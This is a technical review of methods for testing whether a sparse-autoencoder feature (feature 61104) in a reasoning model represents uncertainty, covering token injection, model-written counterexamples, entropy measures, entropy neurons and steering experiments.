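The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other sources, cut into passages of 64 tokens. For each feature, 500 passages stayed as they were and 500 received some of the feature's top words. Suppose these words include "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", and a passage begins "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday". One strategy puts the words at the front, giving "wait maybe perhaps The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday". Another spreads them out, giving "The council wait approved the new maybe bridge on perhaps Tuesday".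 A third replaces existing words, and a fourth inserts the three words as a list with commas. Four more insert pairs or triples, such as "Hmm, maybe", in case the feature activates only when the words have some context.

For each of the eight strategies, Ma and colleagues computed Cohen's *d* between the altered and unaltered passages, then classified the feature by its largest *d*. The table shows the classes and the results for the SAE that contains feature 61104. The third column converts the lower limit of each class into an AUROC, assuming normal distributions.

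| Class | Cohen's *d* | AUROC at the lower limit | Math traces | General traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 | 19 | 20 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | – | 23 | 41 |

The math traces are R1 and Gemini solutions to 1,000 hard problems, and the general traces answer questions on many subjects. With the top three classes combined, 77 of the 100 candidates were sensitive to words in one set of traces and 59 in the other.

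Ma and colleagues report a range of 45% to 90% of candidates across 22 configurations, where a configuration is a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking measure. That range covers only the 14 main configurations, which use two Gemma-3 models and the distilled R1. The other eight use Llama-3.1-8B, two older Gemma-2 models, or different ranking measures, and including them widens the range to between 43% and 96%. In the Gemma-2 models, no more than 8% of the candidates in any configuration qualified as token-driven. The effect of wording therefore depends a good deal on the model and its SAE.

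### How much of the activation the words explain

Classifying a feature by the best of eight strategies biases the result upward, because the largest of eight noisy measurements tends to be too large. With 500 passages per condition, the standard error of *d* for a feature with no real response is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 0.063$$

Such a feature would reach 0.2 only if its estimate were off by more than three standard errors. The chance of that is about 0.08% for one strategy and at most 0.6% for eight, so fewer than one candidate in a hundred should enter the weak class by chance.

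Features with small real effects benefit more. If every strategy had a true effect of 0.1 and the errors were independent, the best of the eight would reach 0.2 about 37% of the time. Leaving out the weak class avoids most of this problem, and still leaves between 29% and 75% of candidates in the main configurations, and 58% and 39% in the SAE with feature 61104. Selecting strategies inflates the count somewhat but can't account for most of it.

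A larger problem is that *d* compares altered passages with unaltered ones and ignores how active the feature is on reasoning traces. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on unaltered passages, 0.5 on altered ones and 5 on traces, and the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of passages is 0.5. Its *d* is 0.8, which makes it token-driven, but the words produced only 8% of the increase that the traces produce. It would be better to report that share directly:

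$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\bar{a}_{injected} - \bar{a}_{ordinary}}{\bar{a}_{reasoning} - \bar{a}_{ordinary}}$$

Ma and colleagues give the necessary figures for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the math traces. The mean activation was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after injection and 558.3 on the traces, so injection alone produced 94% of the difference. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, which put the share at only 36%. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the means. This configuration was also the least sensitive of the main ones, with 45 of 100 candidates in the top three classes.

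Some of the increase could come from disrupting the text. Putting words at the front was the most effective strategy for about 70% of the features in this configuration, and any three unconnected words make a strange opening. Testing passages that begin with words such as "table green seven" would show how much of the increase comes from the strange opening.

Checking where a feature activates in reasoning traces can't replace injection. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of each feature's total activation that fell on its top 30 tokens. In 61104's SAE, 69 of the candidates from the general traces had more than half their activation on those tokens, compared with 52 from the math traces. Yet fewer of the general candidates responded to injection. The same reversal occurred in four of the six Gemma-3 comparisons. So even if nearly all of a hedging feature's activation in traces falls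 on "maybe" and "perhaps", those words might not activate it elsewhere.

### Whether the test included feature 61104

Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they never mention feature 61104. It may not have been among their candidates, because they ranked features by the contrast with ordinary text rather than by ReasonScore. The top features also depended on the choice of traces. For the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same for the math and general traces.

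The short inputs also make it less likely that hedging features ranked highly. Ma and colleagues describe the traces as truncated to 64 tokens, which suggests they kept only the openings. An opening usually restates the problem and gives a plan, and much of the doubt comes later. A contrast based on openings would favor features for phrases such as "Okay, so I need to find".

The paper publishes full interpretations of 20 features, all from Gemma-3-4B and the general traces. None mentions hedging or doubt, and most describe planning phrases such as "First" and "I need to".

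The figures of 77% and 59% are therefore only a loose guide to feature 61104. It was selected for being active near words like "maybe", so it is more likely to respond to those words, although ReasonScore penalizes features tied to a single word. Testing this directly would take little time or effort, since Ma and colleagues have released their code, and selecting and injecting 100 candidates takes about an hour on one GPU.

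### Searching for counterexamples

A feature can pass token injection and still depend entirely on wording. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B passed, but it turned out to respond to the phrase "First, I need to", which is longer than any sequence the test inserts. To catch such cases, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. The search works as follows:

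1. Gemini receives the feature's top words and several reasoning passages that strongly activate it, with the activation at each token. It proposes a pattern that the feature may be detecting.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages, which should keep the reasoning and avoid the pattern.
3. The researchers run all ten texts through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each.
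4. The cycle repeats up to ten times and stops early once there are three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini reviews the evidence and classifies the feature as genuine or as a confound, meaning that it detects something that merely accompanies reasoning.

The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A text without reasoning is a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of that maximum. A paraphrase is a false negative if the feature's activation stays below 5% of the maximum. For a feature with a maximum of 700, the thresholds are 350 and 35.

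Feature 4010's top passages were solutions to simple arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. These are its counterexamples:

| No reasoning, but the feature is active | Reasoning kept, but the feature is inactive |
|---|---|
| "First, I need to unlock the front door", then remarks about the key and the lock | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", then adding 2 to get 9 |
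| "First, I need to wipe the table", then remarks about crumbs and paper towels | Dividing 9 cookies among 3 people to get 3 each |
| "First, I need to put on my heavy coat", then remarks about the cold | Subtracting 1 lost stamp from Lily's 6 to get 5 |

Gemini noted an activation of about 677 for both mathematical planning and wiping the table. It concluded that the feature detects the phrase and is most active on the "I" within it.

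Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. Seven of the 12 less confident verdicts were on features from the SAE that contains feature 61104. Gemini gave another 126 verdicts for the additional configurations and again classified no features as genuine. These totals may count some features more than once, since a feature can be a candidate in more than one configuration.

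An appendix table on search speed gives a total of 153 features instead of 248, although it is supposed to include every feature analyzed in the main experiments. The same numbers appear in an earlier version of the paper, in which fewer features had passed token injection, so the table is probably left over from that version.

### Whether the counterexamples are fair

Even a fairly reliable feature could fail this search. Gemini can write up to 50 candidates of each kind and needs only three of each to succeed. If each candidate had a 10% chance of success, Gemini would find three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time.

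Most of the features were probably much less reliable than that. In the table with 153 features, 75% of the searches finished within two rounds, so at least three of at most ten candidates of each kind succeeded. But in the earlier version of the paper, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts instead of paraphrasing the top passages, so these speeds may not apply to the final results. Reporting the success rate over a fixed number of candidates would show how reliable the features were.

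It is also unclear whether any feature could pass these tests. Ma and colleagues had no feature known to represent reasoning to try them on, and finding one would be difficult. This is easier for uncertainty, because a researcher can train a linear probe to predict answer entropy and run the same tests on its output.

Some of the false positives arguably contain reasoning. Ma and colleagues count deliberative planning as a reasoning process, yet in one false positive for feature 4510, a narrator plans an escape through a ventilation shaft before the guards return. Another, for feature 14872, describes working out whether a car's tires need air by looking up the recommended pressure. A feature that represented planning should be active on both. The texts about the front door and the heavy coat are better counterexamples because they contain little besides the phrase.

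The paraphrases vary in quality too. Feature 491 was strongly active on passages in which a first-person narrator decides what to consider about the ethics of AI. One of its paraphrases states that the ethical risks are greatest during data collection. This keeps the subject but removes the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive. Paraphrases for features 1123 and 14872 also drop the first person, though they keep the arithmetic.

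Other paraphrases preserve much more of the original. One for feature 444 begins "I have to subtract 27 from 100" and then explains why borrowing is necessary. It keeps the narrator, the plan and the calculation, but the feature's activation still fell below the 5% limit. Paraphrases like this one are much stronger evidence against a feature.

Paraphrases need particular care when the feature represents uncertainty, because turning deliberation into a finished statement often removes the doubt along with the hedging words. For example, an invented trace about sharing toys might read, "Hmm, maybe Alex gets a share too. I'm not sure whether to divide by 3 or 4." The paraphrase "The toys are divided among three siblings" settles the question, so an uncertainty feature should be inactive on it. A fair paraphrase would drop the original hedging words but leave the narrator undecided: "Does Alex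 get a share too? The question doesn't tell me. Dividing by 3 fits, and so does dividing by 4."

### Should a response to "maybe" count against an uncertainty feature?

A genuine feature should not activate on associated words alone, but this rule is harder to apply to uncertainty than to reasoning, because "maybe" usually expresses doubt, while "First, I need to" can introduce almost anything. A feature for described doubt should activate on "Maybe the bridge will open in May", so that activation would not be a reason to reject it.

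If the feature represents the model's own uncertainty, whether it should respond to an inserted word depends on whether the word changes that uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that inserting an expression of doubt can change how a model continues. An inserted "maybe" could therefore make the model less sure, in which case the feature should respond.

To test whether wording alone activates a feature, a researcher needs a problem for which the entropy of the model's answers can be measured. Most passages from the Pile won't work because they contain no question for the model to answer. Suppose a model answers 12 in all 20 continuations of a partial trace, and inserting "maybe" into the trace raises a feature's activation from 0.3 to 3.0. If the model still answers 12 every time, the feature has responded to the word without a measurable change in uncertainty. If it now answers 12 in 13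 continuations and 15 in the other seven, the increase could reflect real uncertainty.

Even in the first case, the feature might respond to both the word and the model's uncertainty. To check this, the researcher should also insert the word into traces where the model was already unsure and see whether the activation rises well above 3.0.

### Token injection for hedging features

The adapted test starts with problems that the model answers the same way every time. Twenty identical answers are a reasonable minimum, although a model that gave a different answer 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing them.

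The researcher then adds hedging words in contexts that give the model no reason to doubt its answer. Natural sentences work better than loose words, because they avoid the strangeness of "wait maybe perhaps The council". Each sentence needs a control that differs only in the hedge:

| Context | With a hedge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The note on the shop door reads "Maybe back at noon". | The note on the shop door reads "Back at noon". |
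| Polite request | Could you perhaps give the answer in centimeters? | Could you give the answer in centimeters? |
| Fiction | Maybe the boat had sailed, Ines thought, and she began to run. | The boat had sailed, Ines thought, and she began to run. |

The quotation and the story can be part of a word problem, as long as the answer doesn't depend on them. After adding each sentence, the researcher samples 20 new answers and keeps only the cases in which all 20 are still identical.

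A word detector should be more active on all three hedged sentences than on their controls. A feature for described doubt should respond mainly to the story, where Ines doesn't know whether the boat has left, and perhaps to the note, but not to the polite request. A feature for the model's own uncertainty should respond to none of them.

The words should come from the feature's top tokens, as in the original test. The test should also include whole phrases such as "I'm not sure this is right", because a feature can stay inactive on every short sequence and still depend on a longer one, as feature 4010 shows.

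The researcher should also record where in the text the feature is active. Ma and colleagues take only the highest activation in a passage, which doesn't distinguish a brief peak on "maybe" from activation that lasts until the model answers. A feature that only detects words should return to its usual level within a few tokens. Lasting activation would fit a state of uncertainty better, although the feature could instead be tracking a thinking-aloud style, which can last just as long.

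### Counterexamples for hedging features

Token injection can show that a feature responds to words when the model is sure. It can't show whether the feature misses uncertainty when the words are absent. For that, the researcher needs texts that leave the model undecided without any hedging words. Pairs of texts that differ only in whether the problem gets resolved are useful here:

| Unresolved | Resolved |
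|---|---|
| Adding the columns gives 340. Adding the rows gives 352. I checked both sums twice. | Adding the columns gives 340. Adding the rows gives 352. The column sum leaves out a 12. |
| There are 12 toys. Three shares give 4 each, and four shares give 3 each. The question fits both. | There are 12 toys. Three shares give 4 each, and four shares give 3 each. Alex keeps none, so it's three. |

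The two texts in each pair share most of their vocabulary and style, so a feature that is active only on the unresolved text can't be responding to those shared properties. It could still be detecting the contradiction rather than the model's uncertainty. Sampling several continuations of each text helps separate the two, because a model can detect the contradiction and still give the same answer every time. A text should count as a case of uncertainty only if the sampled answers vary substantially, for example if the most common answer appears in no more than 12 of 20 continuations.

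A language model can write many more hedged texts on which the model under study should stay confident, and unhedged texts on which it should be uncertain. After each round, the writing model would receive the activations and try to write better counterexamples, as Gemini did. Its instructions for paraphrasing should require it to keep the first person and leave unresolved questions unresolved.

This search would be more reliable than the original in one respect, because sampling 20 answers for each text gives an independent measurement of the model's uncertainty. Ma and colleagues measured the feature's activation on texts that Gemini wrote "without reasoning", but they had no independent measurement of whether those texts contained reasoning. With the sampled answers, a hedged text doesn't count as a false positive if it makes the model uncertain, and a text meant to create uncertainty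 doesn't count as a false negative if it fails to do so. Checking 100 candidate texts takes 2,000 continuations, which is feasible for an eight-billion-parameter model.

The texts also need to be longer than 64 tokens. An excerpt from the middle of a trace may not include the problem, and without the problem there is no definite answer for the model to be certain or uncertain about. Each candidate text should therefore contain the whole problem and the trace up to the point of interest.

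The original thresholds can stay. A hedged text is a false positive if the model is sure but the feature exceeds half of its maximum, and a text without hedges is a false negative if the model is unsure but the feature stays below 5%. The researcher should report both rates over all texts that passed the sampling check, including those with activations between the two thresholds. If the feature were active on 45 of 50 hedged texts despite identical answers, and on only 2 of 50 unresolved problems without hedges, the label "uncertainty" would be very hard to defend. Counts of 10 and 30 would suggest a mixed feature that responds to some hedges and also detects some uncertainty in texts without them.

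## Checking the feature against measured uncertainty and correctness

A feature that passes the wording tests can still track something other than the model's uncertainty, such as the subject of the problem. The next check is to run the model on many problems, measure how unsure it is of each answer, and see whether the feature's activation rises with measured uncertainty. Correctness is also worth recording, separately from uncertainty.

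### Yardsticks of uncertainty

Answer entropy is the most direct measure of uncertainty. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compute it from the model's probabilities for the answer letters. With a reasoning model, those probabilities mostly reflect what the trace has already concluded, so researchers must instead sample several complete traces and count the answers. Two other measures are agreement and stated confidence. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. Checking the feature against counts of hedging words would be circular, since the search for the feature started from those words.

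The table shows invented results for four problems, each with 12 as the correct answer and ten samples:

| Sampled answers | Answer entropy | Agreement | Stated confidence | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ten times | 0 bits | 1.0 | 95% | Right |
| 15 ten times | 0 bits | 1.0 | 95% | Wrong |
| 12 five times, 15 three times, 9 twice | 1.49 bits | 0.5 | 60% | Right |
| 15 five times, 12 three times, 9 twice | 1.49 bits | 0.5 | 60% | Wrong |

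The model is sure and wrong on the problem in the second row. An ideal uncertainty feature would be inactive in the top two rows and equally active in the bottom two. Its AUROC for predicting wrong answers on these problems would be only 0.5, so a researcher who tested it only against correctness would reject it.

Reasoning made matching wrong answers more common in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, including MATH-500. With reasoning off, a high log-probability predicted that the eight-billion-parameter model's answer was right, but with reasoning on, it predicted that the answer was wrong. Asking other models doesn't solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes with high confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all got the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong. On questions that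 both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, GPT-4.1's average self-agreement was at least 0.84.

The opposite mistake is to call a correctness signal "confidence". Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained linear probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions, and got AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. The probes did far better than measures of output uncertainty on these questions, but about the same as those measures on standard questions. Cho and colleagues call what the probes detect "confidence", although it is most useful where the model's output gives no sign of doubt.

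The measures of uncertainty also differ from one another. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how well stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers predicted correctness in three reasoning models. On mathematics tasks with two samples per question, the AUROC was 0.73 for stated confidence, 0.71 for agreement and 0.84 for the average of the two. Averaging wouldn't help that much if both measures carried the same information. Agreement is also very coarse with two samples, since it can only be 0.5 or 1.

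*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper conflict in Qwen2.5-14B. Stated confidence correlated positively with token probabilities in 15 of 16 settings, but often negatively with certainty measured by entropy over the answer options. This may be partly because the entropy comparison defined stated confidence as the model's average confidence across all the options. By that definition, a model that gives one of four options 100% and the rest 0% averages 25%, so it looks less confident than an undecided model that gives every option 50% and averages 50%.

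### Measuring uncertainty at a single token

A hedging feature is active at particular tokens, so the researcher needs to know how unsure the model was at those tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that cuts a response off at each token, samples many continuations and tallies their final answers. In GPT-3.5, a single token could raise the model's confidence in an answer from low to high.

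Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One problem says that a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit and asks what the profit or loss would be if it sold for 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, then wrote "we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the answer distribution moved sharply from the correct answer, a 3% profit, to a 3% loss, and the model's uncertainty largely disappeared. Someone looking only for hedges would have missed this change because "loss" is an ordinary word.

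This takes millions of tokens for a single response, so Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the answer distribution from Llama's residual stream. They measured its error as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations for the same text, which gave it access to the wording but not to Llama's internal state. The Gemma probe's error was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the Llama probe and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available from the text. The remaining difference could reflect Llama's internal state, or just that Gemma is a smaller model and represents the text less well. The experiment covered only ten problems.

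The same control would work well for hedging features. If another model's activations predict the uncertainty just as well as the feature does, the feature may contain no information beyond what is in the text. Next-token entropy takes much less compute than resampling but can't replace it, because entropy can stay low at every position even when the final answer varies between runs (*Uncertainty Under the Curve*, 2025).

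### Separating uncertainty from error

To sort features by their response to uncertainty and error, Patel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They called the model confident on the quarter of questions with the lowest answer entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest, and left out the middle half. This gave four groups:

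| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

The answers in A and C are all right but differ in confidence, and those in A and B are all confident but differ in correctness. For each feature, the paper used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, to test whether activations were higher in C than in A, and in B than in A. A feature passed if the difference was positive and p was below 0.05.

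| Feature group | Higher when uncertain | Higher when wrong | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

They then suppressed features at the last token of the prompt. For a set of features $S$, this replaces the residual stream vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,W_{dec,i}$$

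The edit leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Patel and colleagues suppressed up to five features per layer from each group, one at a time, and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed the mixed features that passed, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma, together on about 7,000 new questions. As a control, they put random features through the same screening.

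| Suppressed features | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Of the 137 pure incorrectness features tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature at layer 31 lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.21 percentage points. Suppressing together the 63 of 160 pure uncertainty features that passed the screening lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy.

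Patel and colleagues conclude that the mixed features harm the model's output, but the accuracy gains are weak evidence for this. Llama's net gain is 77 questions, which is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 1,500 answers switched between right and wrong. Gemma's net gain is 14, which lowers the limit to about 50 switches, and suppressing 39 features could easily cause more than that.

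The fall in entropy is large, but it isn't clearly an improvement. If the entropies use natural logarithms, then on a question with average entropy and three equally probable less likely options, the probability of Llama's top answer would rise from about 75% to 96%. Accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. This suggests that suppressing the mixed features made the model far more overconfident, and that those features had been usefully limiting its confidence.

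Three mixed features from layer 18 predicted whether Llama was right with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for output entropy alone. If the model answered only when a classifier based on the three features gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of the questions with 81% accuracy. This is impressive for three features from the middle of the network, but entropy would probably do about as well, and Patel and colleagues don't test whether adding the features to entropy improves the predictions.

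### How far the groups can be trusted

Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple tests. If they tested 5,000 for higher activation on wrong answers, about 125 would pass a two-sided test in the required direction by chance. In Llama, 357 passed. A third of those could then be false positives, although the features with large effects are probably real.

The "pure" labels are weaker still, because a feature counts as pure if it passes one test and fails the other. A feature can fail a test because there were too few questions to detect a difference, and confident wrong answers are probably the rarest kind. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead, 90.2% of Llama's mixed features stayed in their group, but only 38.7% of the pure uncertainty features and 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features did.

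The models also answered with a single letter, and the features may play a different role when a model writes thousands of tokens before answering. The 700 uncertainty features therefore can't simply be treated as candidates for what a hedging feature represents.

The design would transfer well. A researcher could collect uses of "maybe" from many traces, sample 20 continuations from just after each one, and sort the uses by how much the answers vary and whether the most common answer is right. Comparing the feature's activation on "maybe" between the equivalents of C and A would hold the word and correctness fixed. Using positions from the same problem, at similar points in the trace, would also reduce the effect of difficulty. Because the researcher has chosen the feature in advance, one test is enough, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

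### Features that rescale the output

A feature could track entropy closely without representing any doubt about the problem. Patel and colleagues found that pure uncertainty features in late layers reached Cohen's *d* above 6, while the other two groups stayed below 0.8. Such a high value suggests that some of these features do little more than reflect the output distribution or control how spread out it is.

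Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how such a control works. They studied entropy neurons, individual units in the last layer's MLP that add large vectors to the residual stream. These vectors are nearly orthogonal to the output vectors for words, but they still affect the output because the model normalizes the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a measure of its size. A larger vector increases the divisor, which shrinks all the logits.

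Suppose the logits for four answers are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and an entropy neuron doubles the length of the residual stream vector. Normalization then halves the logits to 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The probability of the top answer falls from 0.71 to 0.48 and the entropy rises from 1.32 to 1.83 bits, but the ranking stays the same. The neuron lowers the model's confidence without adding information about which answer is right.

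To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with the normalization divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from five families, with up to seven billion parameters. They describe one in GPT-2 Small as a hedging mechanism (hedging in the probabilities, not in words like "maybe") because it slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model confidently predicts the wrong token.

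The same neuron raises entropy when text repeats, countering the model's high confidence that the repetition will continue. Reasoning traces often restate the problem and earlier steps, so a feature connected to this mechanism could be active there even if the model is not uncertain about its answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context more generally.

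Later work supports the mechanism but also shows its limits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium changed its entropy much more than its prediction loss. Versions of the model without normalization were overconfident, but losing these neurons' function didn't fully explain why. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

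SAEs can learn features for this mechanism too. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a pair of features in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B whose combined activation correlated strongly with output entropy. Removing the information along their direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers froze the normalization. Searching for correlations with entropy would find such features. Searching for sparse, readable hedging features would probably miss them, because many are active on more than 10% of tokens, and they are hard to interpret from their top examples and tend to promote meaningless tokens.

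Rescaling can explain some of Patel and colleagues' results, but not all. It never changes which answer is most likely, so the layer 31 feature that lowered accuracy by 10 points must do something else. The mixed features fit the rescaling explanation better, since suppressing them lowered entropy a great deal but barely changed accuracy. Repeating the suppression with the normalization frozen would show how much of the entropy drop comes from rescaling.

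Feature 61104 is at layer 19 of 32, well before the final normalization, which makes pure rescaling less likely. A simple check is to measure the feature at places where the next word is uncertain but the answer isn't, such as a choice between "so" and "therefore" after a finished calculation. A feature that represents uncertainty about the answer should be inactive there.

### Predicting errors and causing them

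A feature that predicts errors well may have no part in causing them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) examines this difference in an audit that used Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters and eight multiple-choice datasets. The audit presented each question in three formats and with the answers in several orders to identify features that depend on the layout or the answer letter.

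Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each candidate feature on how strongly it was associated with the answer letter, the prompt format, the order of the answers and the text's topic or length. They rejected any feature that ranked in the top fifth on at least one of these. This and other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. They selected 55 of those for interventions, in which they set a feature's activation to zero, to its average or to a higher value.

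SAE features did contain information about errors and uncertainty. At the last token of the prompt, they predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715 and explained a median of 28.5% of the variance in answer entropy. The audit also tested short rationales of up to 80 tokens, the closest it came to reasoning traces. Features from the rationales predicted errors slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.740, but explained only 10.6% of the variance in entropy. The averages cover somewhat different runs, but they are another reason to test uncertainty and correctness separately.

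The interventions rarely changed an answer. The table includes features from HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted for comparison. The margin is the difference between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

| Features and position | Interventions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
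|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question and options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random, question and options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

In the question and answer options, the selected features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random features did (0.189% against 0.058%), but they also made about as many correct answers wrong. The direction of the effect wasn't stable when the format or the order of the answers changed. HalluSAE's features moved the margin far more but didn't reliably correct errors, and 95.5% of them failed the test for layout and topic every time HalluSAE selected them.

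Random features also predicted errors almost as well as chosen ones. In HalluSAE, classifiers that started from 100 chosen features had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers that started from 100 random active features. An AUROC for correctness therefore means little without a random-feature baseline. Patel and colleagues included random features in their suppression experiment but compared their predictive result only with entropy and the other feature groups. Three random features would probably do worse than 100, but the comparison is easy to run.

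The audit doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues' suppression results, because the audit changed one feature at a time and Patel and colleagues changed dozens. A failure to correct errors isn't evidence against an uncertainty feature either, since changing how sure a model is doesn't give it the right answer. Tests of such a feature should instead measure the spread of the model's answers and whether it goes back to check its work.

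## Suppressing and amplifying the feature

A feature's activation can correlate with a model's uncertainty without affecting what the model does next. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activation while the model is generating text and compare the resulting reasoning traces with traces from the unmodified model. This can change how much the model hedges, how long it reasons and how often it is right. None of these changes alone shows that the feature represents uncertainty, because a feature that only makes the word "wait" more likely could also cause them.

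### Two kinds of edit

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \gamma\,f_i^{max}\,W_{dec,i}$$

Here $f_i^{max}$ is the feature's highest activation on a reference set of texts, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. Galichin and colleagues used a strength of 2. For a feature with a maximum of 6, steering adds 12 units of its direction at each token the model generates, even where the feature would normally be inactive.

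To suppress the feature, the researcher encodes the vector with the SAE, sets the feature's activation to zero, and decodes the result. These steps alone would also discard whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Patel and colleagues used the version that adds the reconstruction error back, which subtracts only the feature's own contribution.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues cover both kinds of edit with one formula, in which $\tau$ is the activation the researcher wants:

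$$x' = x + \big(\tau - f_i(x)\big)\,W_{dec,i}$$

Setting $\tau$ to zero suppresses the feature, and setting it above the current activation amplifies it.

The toy vector (2.6, 0.8) from the introduction to SAEs shows how much the two edits can differ in size. Its first feature has an activation of 2 along (1, 0), so suppressing that feature gives (0.6, 0.8). If the feature's maximum is 3, steering at a strength of 2 gives (8.6, 0.8), which is about three times as long as the original vector.

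Suppression tests whether the model normally relies on the feature. If nothing changes, the feature may be irrelevant, or other features may carry the same information. Amplification tests what the feature can cause, but those effects may never occur at its usual strength.

### How promoting "wait" can cause rechecking

Ma and colleagues describe how steering with a feature that simply detects the word "wait" could make a model look more reflective. The added direction makes the model more likely to write "wait". Once it does, it rechecks, because it has learned from its training data that a recheck usually follows that word. The feature produces only the word, and the recheck is the model's ordinary response to its own text.

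Experiments that change only the text support this account. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, took 100 responses by a small distilled R1 model that contained no "wait" and inserted one in each. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. For example, a probability of 0.01% per token would rise to 1%, increasing the chance of at least one more "wait" in those 20 tokens from 0.2% to 18%.

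Word choice also affects trace length. When Ding and colleagues penalized eight expressions, including "wait", "maybe" and "hmm", responses to MATH-500 became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy. *CALM* (2026) suppresses tokens that tend to set off further reasoning, but only once the model has given the same trial answer twice in a row. This cut the remaining tokens by 19.9% at similar accuracy. If a steering experiment finds more hedges, more rechecks and longer traces, a change in vocabulary could therefore explain all three.

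### Amplifying feature 61104

Galichin and colleagues amplified each of their 46 accepted features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the best nine and feature 3942, which had shortened responses with little loss of accuracy, on three benchmarks. Their table covers seven of these ten features. Accuracy comes from a majority vote over four responses, and length is the average in thousands of tokens.

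| Feature | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | GPQA Diamond accuracy | AIME length | MATH-500 length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
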